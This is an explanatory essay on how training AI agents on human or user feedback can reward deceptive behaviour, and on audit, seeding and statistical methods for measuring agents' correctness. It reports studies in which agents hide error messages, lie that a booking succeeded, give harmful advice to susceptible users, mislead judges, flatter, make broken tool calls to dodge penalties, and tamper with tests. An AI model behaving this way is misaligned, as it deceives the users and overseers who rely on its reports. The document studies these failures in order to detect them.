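Agents do much of their work where the operator can't see it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses mathematically what happens when people reward an agent based on a partial view. In one example, an agent installs two pieces of software by typing commands, and a person judges it by reading the log. The agent can add a few characters to a command so that the computer discards any error message. If the installation then fails, the log contains nothing about it, and the person can't tell whether the agent hid a failure or never tried.

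An example with invented numbers shows when hiding errors is worthwhile. The installation succeeds half the time, and a success is worth 10 points. A failure is worth −10 points if the error message appears and −12 if it doesn't, because a hidden fault takes longer to fix. Reporting errors is therefore worth 0 points on average, and hiding them is worth −1.

But suppose that a person who sees no message thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent hid a failure and an 80% chance that it left the system alone, which is worth 0 points. This person would count silence as a loss of only 2.4 points, so the policy of hiding errors would appear to be worth 3.8 points on average. Training would teach the agent to hide errors unless the person put the chance of a hidden failure above 83%.

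The general argument by Lang and colleagues starts from how far the person misjudges the work:

apparent value − true value = overestimate − underestimate

The overestimate is how much the person overrates the work, and the underestimate is how much they underrate it. Either is zero if the person doesn't make that error. Training on the person's judgments produces the agent with the highest average apparent value.

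Suppose the agent that looks best to people is not the best by true value. It looks better than the best agent but is worse, so its apparent value minus its true value is larger. People must therefore overestimate it more on average, or underestimate it less. Lang and colleagues call it deceptive inflation when an agent looks better partly because people overestimate it more. They call it overjustification when an agent makes people underestimate it less but does worse work as a result.

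Overjustification can look like diligence. In another of their examples, a successful installation leaves no trace in the log by default. If the person takes the missing entry to mean that the agent skipped the step, the agent gets a higher reward for printing pages of detail that the person would rather not read. A coding agent could likewise learn to write long reports on changes that didn't need them.

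The theorem doesn't predict how large either effect will be, and it relies on a simplified model in which one person judges consistently from what they believe. If that person knew exactly how the agent tends to behave and reasoned perfectly from it, they could allow for whatever the log leaves out, and the gap between apparent and true value would disappear.

A training program can also account for the person's limited view, if the developer knows what the person sees and believes. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulations. The adjusted training found the best behaviour in three, though the researchers attribute one of those successes to luck. Ordinary training found it in none. The adjustment can fail because a successful installation looks the same to the person whether or not the agent was suppressing errors. The developer then can't learn from the person's choices how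 much they would mind the suppression, no matter how many choices the developer collects.

### Training on simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training would produce such behaviour. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and supplied the feedback. In each round, the researchers collected the conversations with especially good or bad feedback and trained the model to respond more like the good ones and less like the bad ones. The updated model then began a new round. The training method, KTO, can learn from a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single answer, without needing users to compare two.

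One scenario closely resembles the hidden error message example. A user asks the assistant to book something, such as a flight, and the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. The simulated users tended to give bad feedback when the assistant mentioned the error. After training, the assistant told users that the booking had succeeded, tried to talk them out of the trip, or carried on as though it had never tried to book. In other scenarios, the trained model encouraged drug use and theft when the user wanted encouragement, and agreed with extreme political opinions. The original model had mostly behaved well, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

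Williams and colleagues then made only some users susceptible. In a therapy-like scenario, most users rewarded sensible advice, while a minority rewarded encouragement to do something harmful. Even when that minority was 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and gave harmful advice mainly to them. It also did this when the descriptions didn't call these users gullible.

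A small group can have this effect because an assistant that can tell users apart can adapt its style to each of them. Suppose harmful encouragement raises approval among the 2% from 20% to 90% and nothing changes for other users. The overall approval rate rises by 1.4 points, which an evaluator would probably read as a modest improvement. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language didn't reveal the problem either, since the model trained with 2% of users susceptible scored no differently from the original.

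The researchers tried two remedies. First, they mixed examples of safe behaviour into the training data, making up as much as 75% of it. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on the standard tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the remedy had worked. Second, they had another language model remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but in the booking scenario the assistant stopped lying about the booking and learned to steer users away from making one, which is harder to spot. In other scenarios, it learned harmful behaviour from borderline conversations the filter let through.

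Williams and colleagues also asked trained models to write out their reasoning before answering. In that reasoning, the models almost always presented the harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes while openly planning to manipulate them, and rarely gave a harmful motive. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer, so it can't establish what the models were aiming at.

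Because the researchers chose what the simulated users would reward, the experiments show what training can do with such feedback, but not how often real users give it. In one scenario, users who follow harmful advice have a good experience and then rate the assistant more highly, which Williams and colleagues call unrealistic. The booking scenario seems more plausible because the tool error is hidden from users, but the simulated conversations last only two exchanges. A real traveller would eventually discover that they had no ticket. Whether their anger affected the training would depend on how long the company waited before counting the conversation as a success.

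### Does training make people worse judges?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train language models to answer questions about long passages and to write short programs. They then paid people to judge whether the output was right, without telling them whether it came from the model before or after training. The judges had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

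The reward was a proxy for the judges' verdicts. For questions, it came from models trained on earlier human judgments, either of similar answers or of general chatbot replies. For programs, it came from passing the two simplest tests for each task. The researchers chose this reward for programs because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | False approvals before | False approvals after |
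|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely changed the model's correctness. The false approval columns cover only questions and tasks that the model got wrong both before and after training, so they compare how convincing its errors were. The 24.1% and 18.3% increases in the paper's abstract are percentage points.

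People spent slightly longer judging the trained model's programs than the original model's (558 seconds on average, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. The original model's wrong programs usually failed the first test a judge wrote, while the trained model's could pass every one. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with more tangled logic and fewer separate functions, so judges relied more on testing. On the questions, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less.

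In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll conclude that much of this effect may come from major bugs in the training setup. In the question-answering experiments, the code cut the passages so short that the model usually couldn't have worked out the answer, and the reward model didn't see the passages at all. Training could therefore reward little except how convincing an argument sounded. The code also truncated about a third of the programming tasks.

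They corrected one of the three experiments, question answering with the general reward. They supplied the full passages, used a newer model and had it reason before answering. Its accuracy then rose to about 70% during training, and they found no sign that it was gaming the reward. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy didn't return. That pattern may therefore have depended on the older model or the prompt as well as on the missing text. They didn't repeat the tests with human judges or correct the programming experiment.

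The original team replied that the reward was flawed by design, since people short of time can't check a long article either. That fairly describes many operators, but it doesn't explain why the model being trained should also lack the passage. A coding agent can usually read the files it is changing, so it can earn approval by being right. The 24-point increase is therefore poor evidence about ordinary training. At most, it shows that a model can become more persuasive when it can't become more accurate. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and note that training on user feedback has already caused trouble in real products.

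### A flattering update to ChatGPT

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's main models. The updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of honesty or good advice.

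OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

A modest change in the weights of the reward signals can reverse what a model learns. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer one point above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer two points higher. If the thumbs signal carries 20% of the total weight, the honest answer scores 0.4 points higher overall, but at 40% the flattering answer scores 0.2 points higher.

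Before the release, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the positive user results. Those results included thumbs ratings, the same kind of feedback that the new reward used. A model that had learned to earn a thumbs-up through flattery would also do well in the user trial, so the trial was badly suited to detecting sycophancy.

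OpenAI didn't publish an experiment that removed only the thumbs reward, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the flattery that reward caused. User feedback also helped reveal the problem after the full release. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That change should help with advice that people come to regret, but not with errors they never discover.

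### Hearts and goodbyes

Meta ran a controlled test of a similar reward. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained the company's chatbot partly on heart reactions, which users gave to about 0.1% of its messages. They trained a reward model to predict which replies would get a heart and combined it with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. They then randomly assigned real users to one of three versions of the chatbot, each of which received at least a million prompts.

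| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness score comes from a model trained on paid annotators' preferences, so it doesn't directly measure correctness. The paper's introduction describes helpfulness as maintained, but the detailed results show that it fell as the weight on hearts increased. The 28% rise in hearts amounts to about 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages.

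Users often gave a heart as they ended a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The model learned to say goodbye, sometimes in reply to a greeting, and asked about half as many follow-up questions. In the original data, the goodbyes probably reflected satisfied users leaving and didn't cause their satisfaction, but a reward model trained to predict hearts can't distinguish the two.

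Han and colleagues had checked the reward model before using it in training. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its scores correlated at 0.95 with changes in the rate of heart reactions. But none of those versions had been trained directly on hearts, so the check couldn't show how a chatbot would behave after such training. The model correctly predicted that hearts would increase. The developers found the unwanted goodbyes by reading the conversations.

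### How users rate harmful conversations

Training on ratings encourages harmful flattery only if people rate it well. *Who's in Charge?* used a language model to examine more than 500,000 rated exchanges with Claude from late 2024 to late 2025. The model flagged exchanges in which Claude might distort the user's view of reality, make moral judgments for them or take over personal decisions. For example, Claude might confirm a user's belief that people were persecuting them, or write every message the user sent to a romantic partner. In ordinary use, the most common kind of severe case appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

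Users gave flagged conversations a thumbs-up more often than average in all three categories. But ratings were much lower than average when users had already acted on Claude's words, for instance by sending a message it had drafted, which they often regretted. When users had adopted a false belief and showed it in the conversation, ratings were still above average. Most of these users went on believing it, so they had no reason to complain. Ratings therefore seem to reflect only the harm that users notice.

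The comparison doesn't prove that people prefer the harmful version of a reply, because nobody knows how the same users would have rated a better one. Someone in a crisis might give a thumbs-up to any sympathetic answer. But the researchers found the same pattern across topics, which rules out the simplest explanation, that people rate conversations about relationships more generously than those about code.

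They also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out harmful replies, had Claude write 32 replies to each and used the reward model to select the highest-scoring one. Selecting from more replies didn't much change the share of harmful ones. The reward model lacked the tilt found in the users' ratings, but it did little to discourage the behaviour.

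### Agents that influence which cases count

An agent can also raise its score by changing which of its actions receive one. Cursor did this deliberately with Tab, a tool that suggests edits as a programmer types. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 if the programmer accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if they reject it and 0 if Tab shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, then

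expected reward for showing a suggestion = 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Tab therefore learns to show a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If people used both versions equally, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Programmers were interrupted less, which was the aim, but the acceptance rate rose almost entirely because Tab showed fewer suggestions.

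GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that the company originally tuned Copilot for the highest acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also counts the characters that programmers accept and keep. But an early version of its reinforcement learning favoured longer suggestions too strongly and led Copilot to fill them with comments, so GitHub added a penalty for unnecessary comments.

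Cursor accidentally introduced a selection effect when training its coding agent, Composer. According to Jackson and colleagues, Cursor trains Composer on users' responses and releases an updated version as often as every five hours. Composer calls tools to read files or run commands, and Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided a penalty.

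In an invented example, an agent completes 72 of 80 routine tasks and 4 of 20 hard ones, for a success rate of 76%. If it instead makes a broken call on every hard task and the company discards those cases, its measured success rate rises to 72 out of 80, or 90%, although it completes four fewer tasks. Here the agent's own behaviour determines which cases have a known result, whereas the operator or the toolmaker decided this in the earlier examples of selective labels. The missing cases are the ones the agent was most likely to fail.

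Cursor solved this by counting broken calls as failures. A subtler problem arose because part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made. Composer learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit was risky, since it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor couldn't simply penalise questions, because asking is the right response to an ambiguous request. Cursor noticed that Composer was making fewer edits and changed the reward to stop the decline.

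Cursor reports that training on user responses improved Composer 1.5. In a comparison between versions, edits that stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13% and response times fell by 10.3%. The first two changes could reflect better code, but a larger share of edits would also survive if the agent avoided risky ones, and users would complain less if it explained its work more persuasively. Cursor also runs its own tests on each new version before release, but it describes these as a check that nothing has become significantly worse and doesn't report that correctness improved.

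Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when the reward comes from real users. People trying to finish their work will object to it, whereas in a simulation a model that cheats gets a higher score. They also argue that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition, and that each attempt to cheat serves as a bug report.

The argument is convincing for failures that users can see, such as broken calls. It is much weaker for hidden faults, because Cursor usually receives feedback within an hour of an edit, while a missing security check may go unnoticed for months. Cursor's examples also show that users' objections aren't enough. Users presumably disliked the broken calls, but the company had discarded the cases containing them, and it discovered the drop in edits by monitoring how often Composer edited code.

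Cursor expects that agents will work longer between responses and that users will therefore give less frequent but clearer feedback on complete results. Judging a finished feature may well be easier than judging a single edit. But a longer task also contains more steps that the user never sees, and Lang and colleagues expect agents to hide problems when users see only part of their work.

### When training on verdicts improves the work

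Training on verdicts can make an agent more correct as well as more popular. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team trained a model on its engineers' verdicts. Besides the gain on SWE-bench Verified, this raised the share of tasks solved on an internal software benchmark from 14.8% to 28.1%. When the trained model failed a SWE-bench task, it wasted less effort and communicated better than a model trained without the verdicts, according to another model that graded both.

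An agent's performance depends on how the company uses rejections in training. Across three versions of SWE-bench, ordinary training on the logged conversations gave an average score of 41.8%. Leaving out all the work that engineers had rejected lowered the average to 37.2%, while keeping that work but giving it slightly less weight raised it to 44.4%. Rejected work apparently still contains much worth learning, such as sensible steps before the mistake. The largest gains came from a method that explicitly steered the model away from the rejected responses.

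The Qwen Team trained directly on a fixed set of logged conversations. It chose not to train a reward model on the engineers' feedback because it expected a stronger agent to find the differences between that model and what people want. Cursor, like Williams and colleagues, instead trained in repeated rounds, collecting new feedback for each. This lets an agent try tactics not found in earlier logs and learn from the ones that work.

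Agents can game tests too. When the Qwen Team used automated tests as the reward for other coding tasks, agents looked up existing solutions or tampered with the tests. Such shortcuts accounted for 28.57% of results on three versions of SWE-bench, but fell to 0.56% after the team added a check on task quality and monitored what the agents did. But when the reward came from the engineers' verdicts, the tests gave the team a separate measure of whether the work had improved. Cursor published gains only in user responses and speed, so readers can't tell whether the code improved or users were merely less likely to reject it.

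## Study designs that measure correctness more directly

A company that trains or compares agents needs a measure of correctness that operators' verdicts can't influence. The Qwen Team used one, the prewritten tests in SWE-bench, to evaluate its verdict-trained model. In everyday work, nobody has written such tests, and the most direct substitute is a random audit.

### Random audits

A company can draw proposals at random from everything the agent produced and ask experts to judge each one thoroughly. The sample has to include proposals that operators rejected, proposals that a settings rule approved automatically and suggestions that a filter hid. Operators may have checked some proposals on a hunch, but this can't bias the audit because the selection is random. For rejected changes, reviewers have to run them in a copy of the project or work out what the changes would have done.

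Reviewers shouldn't see the operator's verdict, which may sway them. It also makes sense to hide the agent's summary of its own work until they have examined the result, because wording strongly influenced people in the puzzle-game experiment.

If a share p of the agent's proposals is correct and reviewers judge n of them, the 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

With 400 audited proposals and 80% correct, the margin of error is 3.9 percentage points. Reducing it to 2 points requires about 1,540 audits, and reducing it to 1 point requires about 6,150. The size of the log hardly affects the margin unless the audit covers a large part of it. From here on, we assume that the log has the same proportions as the running example but far more than 1,000 proposals.

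Comparing two agents requires auditing more proposals than scoring one. To have an 80% chance of telling an agent that is correct 80% of the time from one that is correct 85% of the time, a company would have to audit about 900 proposals from each. Rare errors are even harder to detect. If one command in 1,000 is destructive, a sample of 400 commands has a two-in-three chance of containing none. Auditors can improve their chances by sampling risky kinds of proposal more often and giving them less weight in the final estimate, provided that the log records what makes them risky.

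The main drawback of audits is the expert time they take. At half an hour each, 400 audits take 200 hours, and hurrying would defeat the purpose. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent felt confident while missing silent defects, because they ran generic checks instead of seeking evidence that could expose a particular fault. Auditors make mistakes too. If 80% of proposals are correct, and auditors fail 5% of the correct ones and pass 10% of the wrong ones, they will report 78%, and a larger sample won't remove that error. Having two reviewers judge some proposals separately shows how often they disagree, but doesn't reveal the mistakes they both make.

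Companies already pay for some expert review, but not of random samples. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of internal agent activity a week, one or two in every thousand, and that people review about 50 of those. Reviewing flagged work is a sensible way to look for serious incidents, but it can't show how often the agents are right or what the monitors miss. Reviewing 50 random transcripts a week would produce an audit of 400 in eight weeks. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes a similar approach, in which companies would record whether anyone had reviewed each AI output in a random sample, then report the share with defects and how long the defects took to surface, by severity.

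An audit of correctness does not measure the effort of supervising an agent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes two systems whose accuracy without supervision differed by only 0.3 percentage points. People had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's to reach the same 76% reliability target.

### Combining an audit with the log

Since the company has the verdicts anyway, it can use them to make the audit more precise. The difference estimator, a method from survey sampling, starts with the approval rate and uses the audit to correct it:

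correctness = approval rate in the whole log + average of (correctness − verdict) in the audit

Correctness and the verdict each count as 1 or 0, so a false approval contributes −1, a rejected correct proposal +1, and everything else 0. In the running example, 14% of proposals are false approvals and 1% are rejected correct proposals. The average is therefore −0.13, and the estimate is 0.93 − 0.13 = 0.80.

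Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed this idea into a general method for medians, regressions and other quantities, with a machine-learning model's predictions in place of the verdicts. They note that their estimate of an average is the difference estimator. Its margin is

margin = 1.96 × √(variance of (correctness − verdict) ÷ n + variance of verdict ÷ N)

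where N is the number of proposals in the log. When the log is large, the second term almost disappears. The first has a variance of 0.133, compared with 0.16 for correctness alone, so the margin for 400 audits falls from 3.9 points to 3.6.

The method doesn't require good verdicts to be right on average, but bad ones can make it less precise. If an operator approved 93% of both correct and wrong proposals, the margin would be 4.6 points, worse than ignoring the log. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by giving the verdicts a weight w:

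correctness = share correct in the audit + w × (approval rate in the log − approval rate in the audit)

A weight of 1 gives the original formula, and a weight of 0 uses the audit alone. The best weight for a large log is the covariance of correctness and verdict divided by the variance of the verdict. In the running example, this weight is 0.71.

| How the company uses 400 audited proposals | 95% margin |
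|---|---|
| Audit alone | 3.9 points |
| Audit split in proportion between production and routine changes | 3.7 |
| Audit plus verdicts, full weight | 3.6 |
| Audit plus verdicts, best weight | 3.5 |
| Misclassification correction, with error rates from the audit | 7.8 |

Even a log of a million verdicts adds only about as much here as 100 extra audits would. Just making sure that a quarter of the audited proposals are production changes achieves about half as much. The misclassification correction, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* compares with prediction-powered inference, does much worse because its formula has a small denominator.

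Logging more verdicts wouldn't further reduce the number of audits needed. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) shows that with plenty of predictions, this number falls by a fraction of roughly R², the squared correlation between prediction and truth. In the running example R² is 0.20, so using the verdicts reduces the number of audits by about a fifth. When both the verdict and the truth are yes-or-no, no other unbiased method can achieve a larger reduction with the same verdicts in large samples. If the operator checked every proposal with the same skill as before, the reduction would rise to 36%.

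A company could raise the saving from 20% to about 25% by predicting correctness from the verdict together with whether the operator checked the proposal and whether it was a production change. It should train the prediction model on separate cases, because *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that using the same cases for training and estimation makes the margins look too small. It should also choose which proposals to audit only after operators have given their verdicts. Operators who know that an expert will look at a proposal may check it more carefully, and the audited verdicts would then not represent the rest of the log.

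Companies sometimes defend a cheap measure by reporting how often it agrees with experts. In the running example, the operator's verdict matches correctness for 85% of proposals, but the approval rate overstates the share of correct proposals by 13 points. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that 85% agreement allows a bias of up to 15 points in either direction. If a company knew only that operators' verdicts were right 85% of the time for each of two agents, it could be sure of ranking them correctly only if the agents differed by more than 30 points.

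### Seeded errors

Seeding is cheaper than auditing because the company knows the right verdict in advance. It places known errors among the real proposals and counts how many the operator rejects:

catch rate = seeded errors rejected ÷ seeded errors shown

Anthropic measured this when it showed testers a dangerous command. One minus the catch rate is P(approve given wrong), which a verdict log can't provide. The catch rate also gives an estimate of how many errors the agent made:

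wrong proposals = real errors that the operator rejected ÷ catch rate

In the original example of 1,000 proposals, the operator rejects 70, and an expert finds that 60 of those were wrong. If the operator catches 30% of seeded errors, the agent made about 60 ÷ 0.3 = 200 errors and was correct 80% of the time. This method requires the expert to judge only 70 proposals, but it assumes that the seeded errors are as hard to spot as the agent's own. If the seeded errors are easier, and the operator catches 60% of them but still only 30% of the agent's own, the method underestimates the agent's errors at 100 and overestimates its accuracy at 90%.

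Airports have long used seeded errors to test the people who examine baggage X-rays. Threat image projection adds a prerecorded image of a gun, bomb or other prohibited item to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed 1.2 million of these images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The target was to add an image to 2.9% of bags, and screeners learned immediately whether they had found it.

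Measuring screeners' catch rates with a reliability of 0.7 took roughly 100 images per screener. At that reliability, 70% of the variation in measured catch rates reflects real differences between screeners. By the last six months it took 189 images per screener, because most screeners were catching nearly everything and so differed little. Screeners may have improved, or they may have learned to recognise the images.

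Buser and colleagues also had the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. Screeners who caught more of the projected images did better on these tests, which suggests that seeded errors can identify the more careful reviewers. However, screeners found the real items in 79% of covert tests, while their catch rate for projected images had risen to around 90% by the later periods. The covert tests used different items and may have been harder, but the gap is a reason not to assume that reviewers catch real errors at the same rate as seeded ones.

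An operator who answers 100 permission prompts a day, 2.9% of them seeded, would take about seven weeks to see 100 seeded errors. The company might have replaced the agent by then. If it wants to evaluate the agent rather than individual operators, it can combine results from many people and finish much sooner.

Seeded errors can look artificial. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had screeners rate a sample of projected images, and 34% contained a visible flaw or an implausible scenario. The share was 8% when the threat item was inside a bag and 65% when it lay among loose things in a tray. Some items seemed to float or to pass through the heel of a shoe. A dangerous command unrelated to the agent's task would stand out similarly. Past audits are probably the best source of realistic errors, since they record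 mistakes the agent has made.

Seeding also raises the error rate that operators expect. If one real proposal in 100 is wrong and the company adds three seeded errors, operators see about four times as many errors. The cell-image experiment by Epping and colleagues suggests that they would then catch more of the real errors. That improves safety, but the catch rate may fall once seeding stops. The company could measure this effect by seeding at different rates for randomly chosen groups of operators.

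Somebody may also act on a seeded error. In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) propose putting deliberate mistakes into AI advice, much as companies send staff fake scam emails. Unannounced drills during normal work are the most realistic but also the riskiest, especially when decisions are rushed or irreversible. In settings such as nuclear command and control, Hunter and colleagues would confine drills to a training environment. For commands, software teams can more safely change only the text on the screen, as Anthropic's vendor did, but that won't work for advice the operator carries out by hand.

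Even harmless drills can damage morale or make people distrust good advice, so Hunter and colleagues recommend explaining each one afterwards. The screeners knew that images would be projected but not when, and operators could reasonably be told the same about drills. A company needs more data to penalise individuals than to get a general picture. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 when results have consequences for people, and reaching that level took between 159 and 324 images per screener.

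Researchers can keep a seeded error the same and vary its supposed source to test whether people miss it because they defer to the agent. Monash University's *AI blind spot* describes a randomised experiment in which more than 1,300 teachers saw work with an unfairly harsh grade. They were less likely to correct the grade when they believed an AI system, rather than another person, had given it.

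### Judging first and checking at random

Another way to detect deference is to ask operators for their own judgment before they see the agent's proposal. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) makes this a condition of effective human review and recommends tracking how often the person and the machine disagree. The bail trial compared cases with and without a recommendation, whereas this design records the same person's judgment on the same case before and after they see the proposal. Auditing the cases in which operators changed their minds then shows whether the agent corrected or misled them.

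To preserve most of the agent's time savings, a company might ask for this on only one task in 20, chosen at random. On the other tasks, operators could write one sentence on what a correct change would have to do. The method suits decisions with few possible answers, such as whether to merge a colleague's code. It suits writing patches less well, because the operator and the agent may fix the same fault differently and both be right.

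The software can also require thorough checks of proposals that the operator would have passed over. In the example of 1,000 proposals, knowing that 200 of the 300 checked ones were correct left a range of 20% to 90% for the agent's overall correctness. Suppose the software now picks 70 of the other 700 at random for experts to judge, and 60 turn out to be correct. The estimate is

(200 + 700 × 60/70) ÷ 1,000 = 80%

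with a margin of about 5.4 points. Each of the 700 had a known 10% chance of selection, so it no longer matters why the operator ignored them. The software should make its selection after the operator has decided what to check, or the operator may start leaving the work to the lottery. Asking the operator to do the extra checks would be cheaper than hiring experts, but this operator catches only 60% of errors even when checking.

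### Waiting for outcomes

Reverted code, reopened support tickets and refunds cost little to collect and don't depend on the operator's opinion at the time of approval. They do depend on somebody finding the fault:

recorded fault rate = true fault rate × chance of discovery

Suppose that 10% of one agent's changes are faulty and people discover 30% of those faults within 90 days. Only 6% of a second agent's changes are faulty, but people discover 60% of those faults in the same period, perhaps because the agent works on code that customers use every day. The second agent has a higher recorded fault rate, 3.6% compared with 3%, even though fewer of its changes are faulty.

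Tracking every change for the same length of time makes comparisons fairer, since older changes have had longer to go wrong. Recording when people discover faults also shows whether they are still finding new ones at the end of the period. Neither method reveals faults that nobody finds, so the company still has to audit a random sample of changes that caused no complaint. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* notes that people and AI often write parts of the same output, so a fault may be hard to attribute unless the company tracks who wrote what. People also revert sound code when plans change, so a revert doesn't always indicate a fault.

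Late outcomes can replace verdicts in the difference estimator, but they may not reduce the number of audits needed by much. If a fifth of changes are faulty and people revert a tenth of the faulty ones and none of the others, the reduction is about 8%.

### AI reviewers

Companies can save expert time by having another AI model do the audit. Some AI reviewers can run code, query databases and inspect files, so they should be able to check the facts themselves. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a false claim could still change these reviewers' verdicts.

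The researchers had four models judge whether agents had completed tasks from five collections, where automatic checks supplied the right answer. Each model judged each item three times, and the researchers took the majority verdict. The model then judged the item three more times with an added note saying that a domain expert had reviewed the work and confidently reached the opposite conclusion. The false note overturned up to 40% of initially correct verdicts, depending on the model and the collection. In one case, a model confirmed that all 200 rows had reached a new database but still judged the work a failure.

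In 67–75% of these reversals by the two Claude models in the study, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, the model investigated, wrote down the right conclusion and then overrode it to agree with the note. Telling these models to investigate harder might not help, since they changed their verdicts slightly more often when they had investigated for longer. Notes that made a confident assertion had much more effect than notes with a request to check for a problem, but even a note whose writer admitted to having "only skimmed this" overturned about one correct verdict in ten.

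Instructing Sonnet 4.6 not to defer to earlier reviews reduced its wrongful reversals from 18% to 5%. But the share of mistaken verdicts that a note corrected also fell, from 30% to 12%, so the model was ignoring good information along with bad. The stronger models in the study were no more resistant than the weaker ones, though newer models may do better. The notes always contradicted the reviewer's original verdict, so the results don't show how often ordinary notes mislead.

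They do show why an AI reviewer shouldn't see the operator's verdict. Suppose a reviewer would otherwise be perfect but goes along with 18% of the operator's mistakes. In the running example, it would wrongly pass 2.5% of all proposals and wrongly fail 0.2%, giving a measured correctness of 82.3% instead of 80%. More reviews wouldn't reduce that bias. The agent's record can have a similar influence if it contains statements such as "all requirements met". In a related experiment, a false claim in the middle of the record had about half the effect of one in the reviewer's instructions.

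Seeded errors can test both human and AI reviewers. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were omissions, which Litvak had created by deleting information instead of inserting a mistake. An AI reviewer of code might likewise notice a faulty security check more easily than a missing one. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, so a system could have scored 100 by objecting to every sentence.

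In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer looked for planted errors in company accounts. When it could look up only one line, it found about a third of them, twice as many as it would have found by choosing at random. With nine lookups it found them all. It also checked more when told that errors were more common, so the share of errors an AI reviewer catches can depend on what the company tells it about the agent.

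An AI reviewer's judgments can replace verdicts in the difference estimator, with people auditing a random sample. Dorner and colleagues prove that this can't save more than half of the human audits if the reviewer is no more accurate at the task than the agent. In their experiments, savings were larger only when the best models of the time judged much weaker ones. Without the human audit, a weak reviewer can rank agents backwards. Suppose several agents answer yes-or-no questions, and all of them get right everything the reviewer gets right. They then differ only on questions the reviewer gets wrong, where it marks correct answers as errors, so the best agent gets the lowest score.

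### Tests, proofs and missing standards

A program can replace the reviewer for some proposals. A test can run the old and the rewritten database query on a copy of the data and count any missing rows. A formal proof can sometimes show that the two queries return the same rows for every possible set of data. *The Verification Horizon* notes that no general procedure can settle such questions for all programs. Proofs therefore have to proceed case by case.

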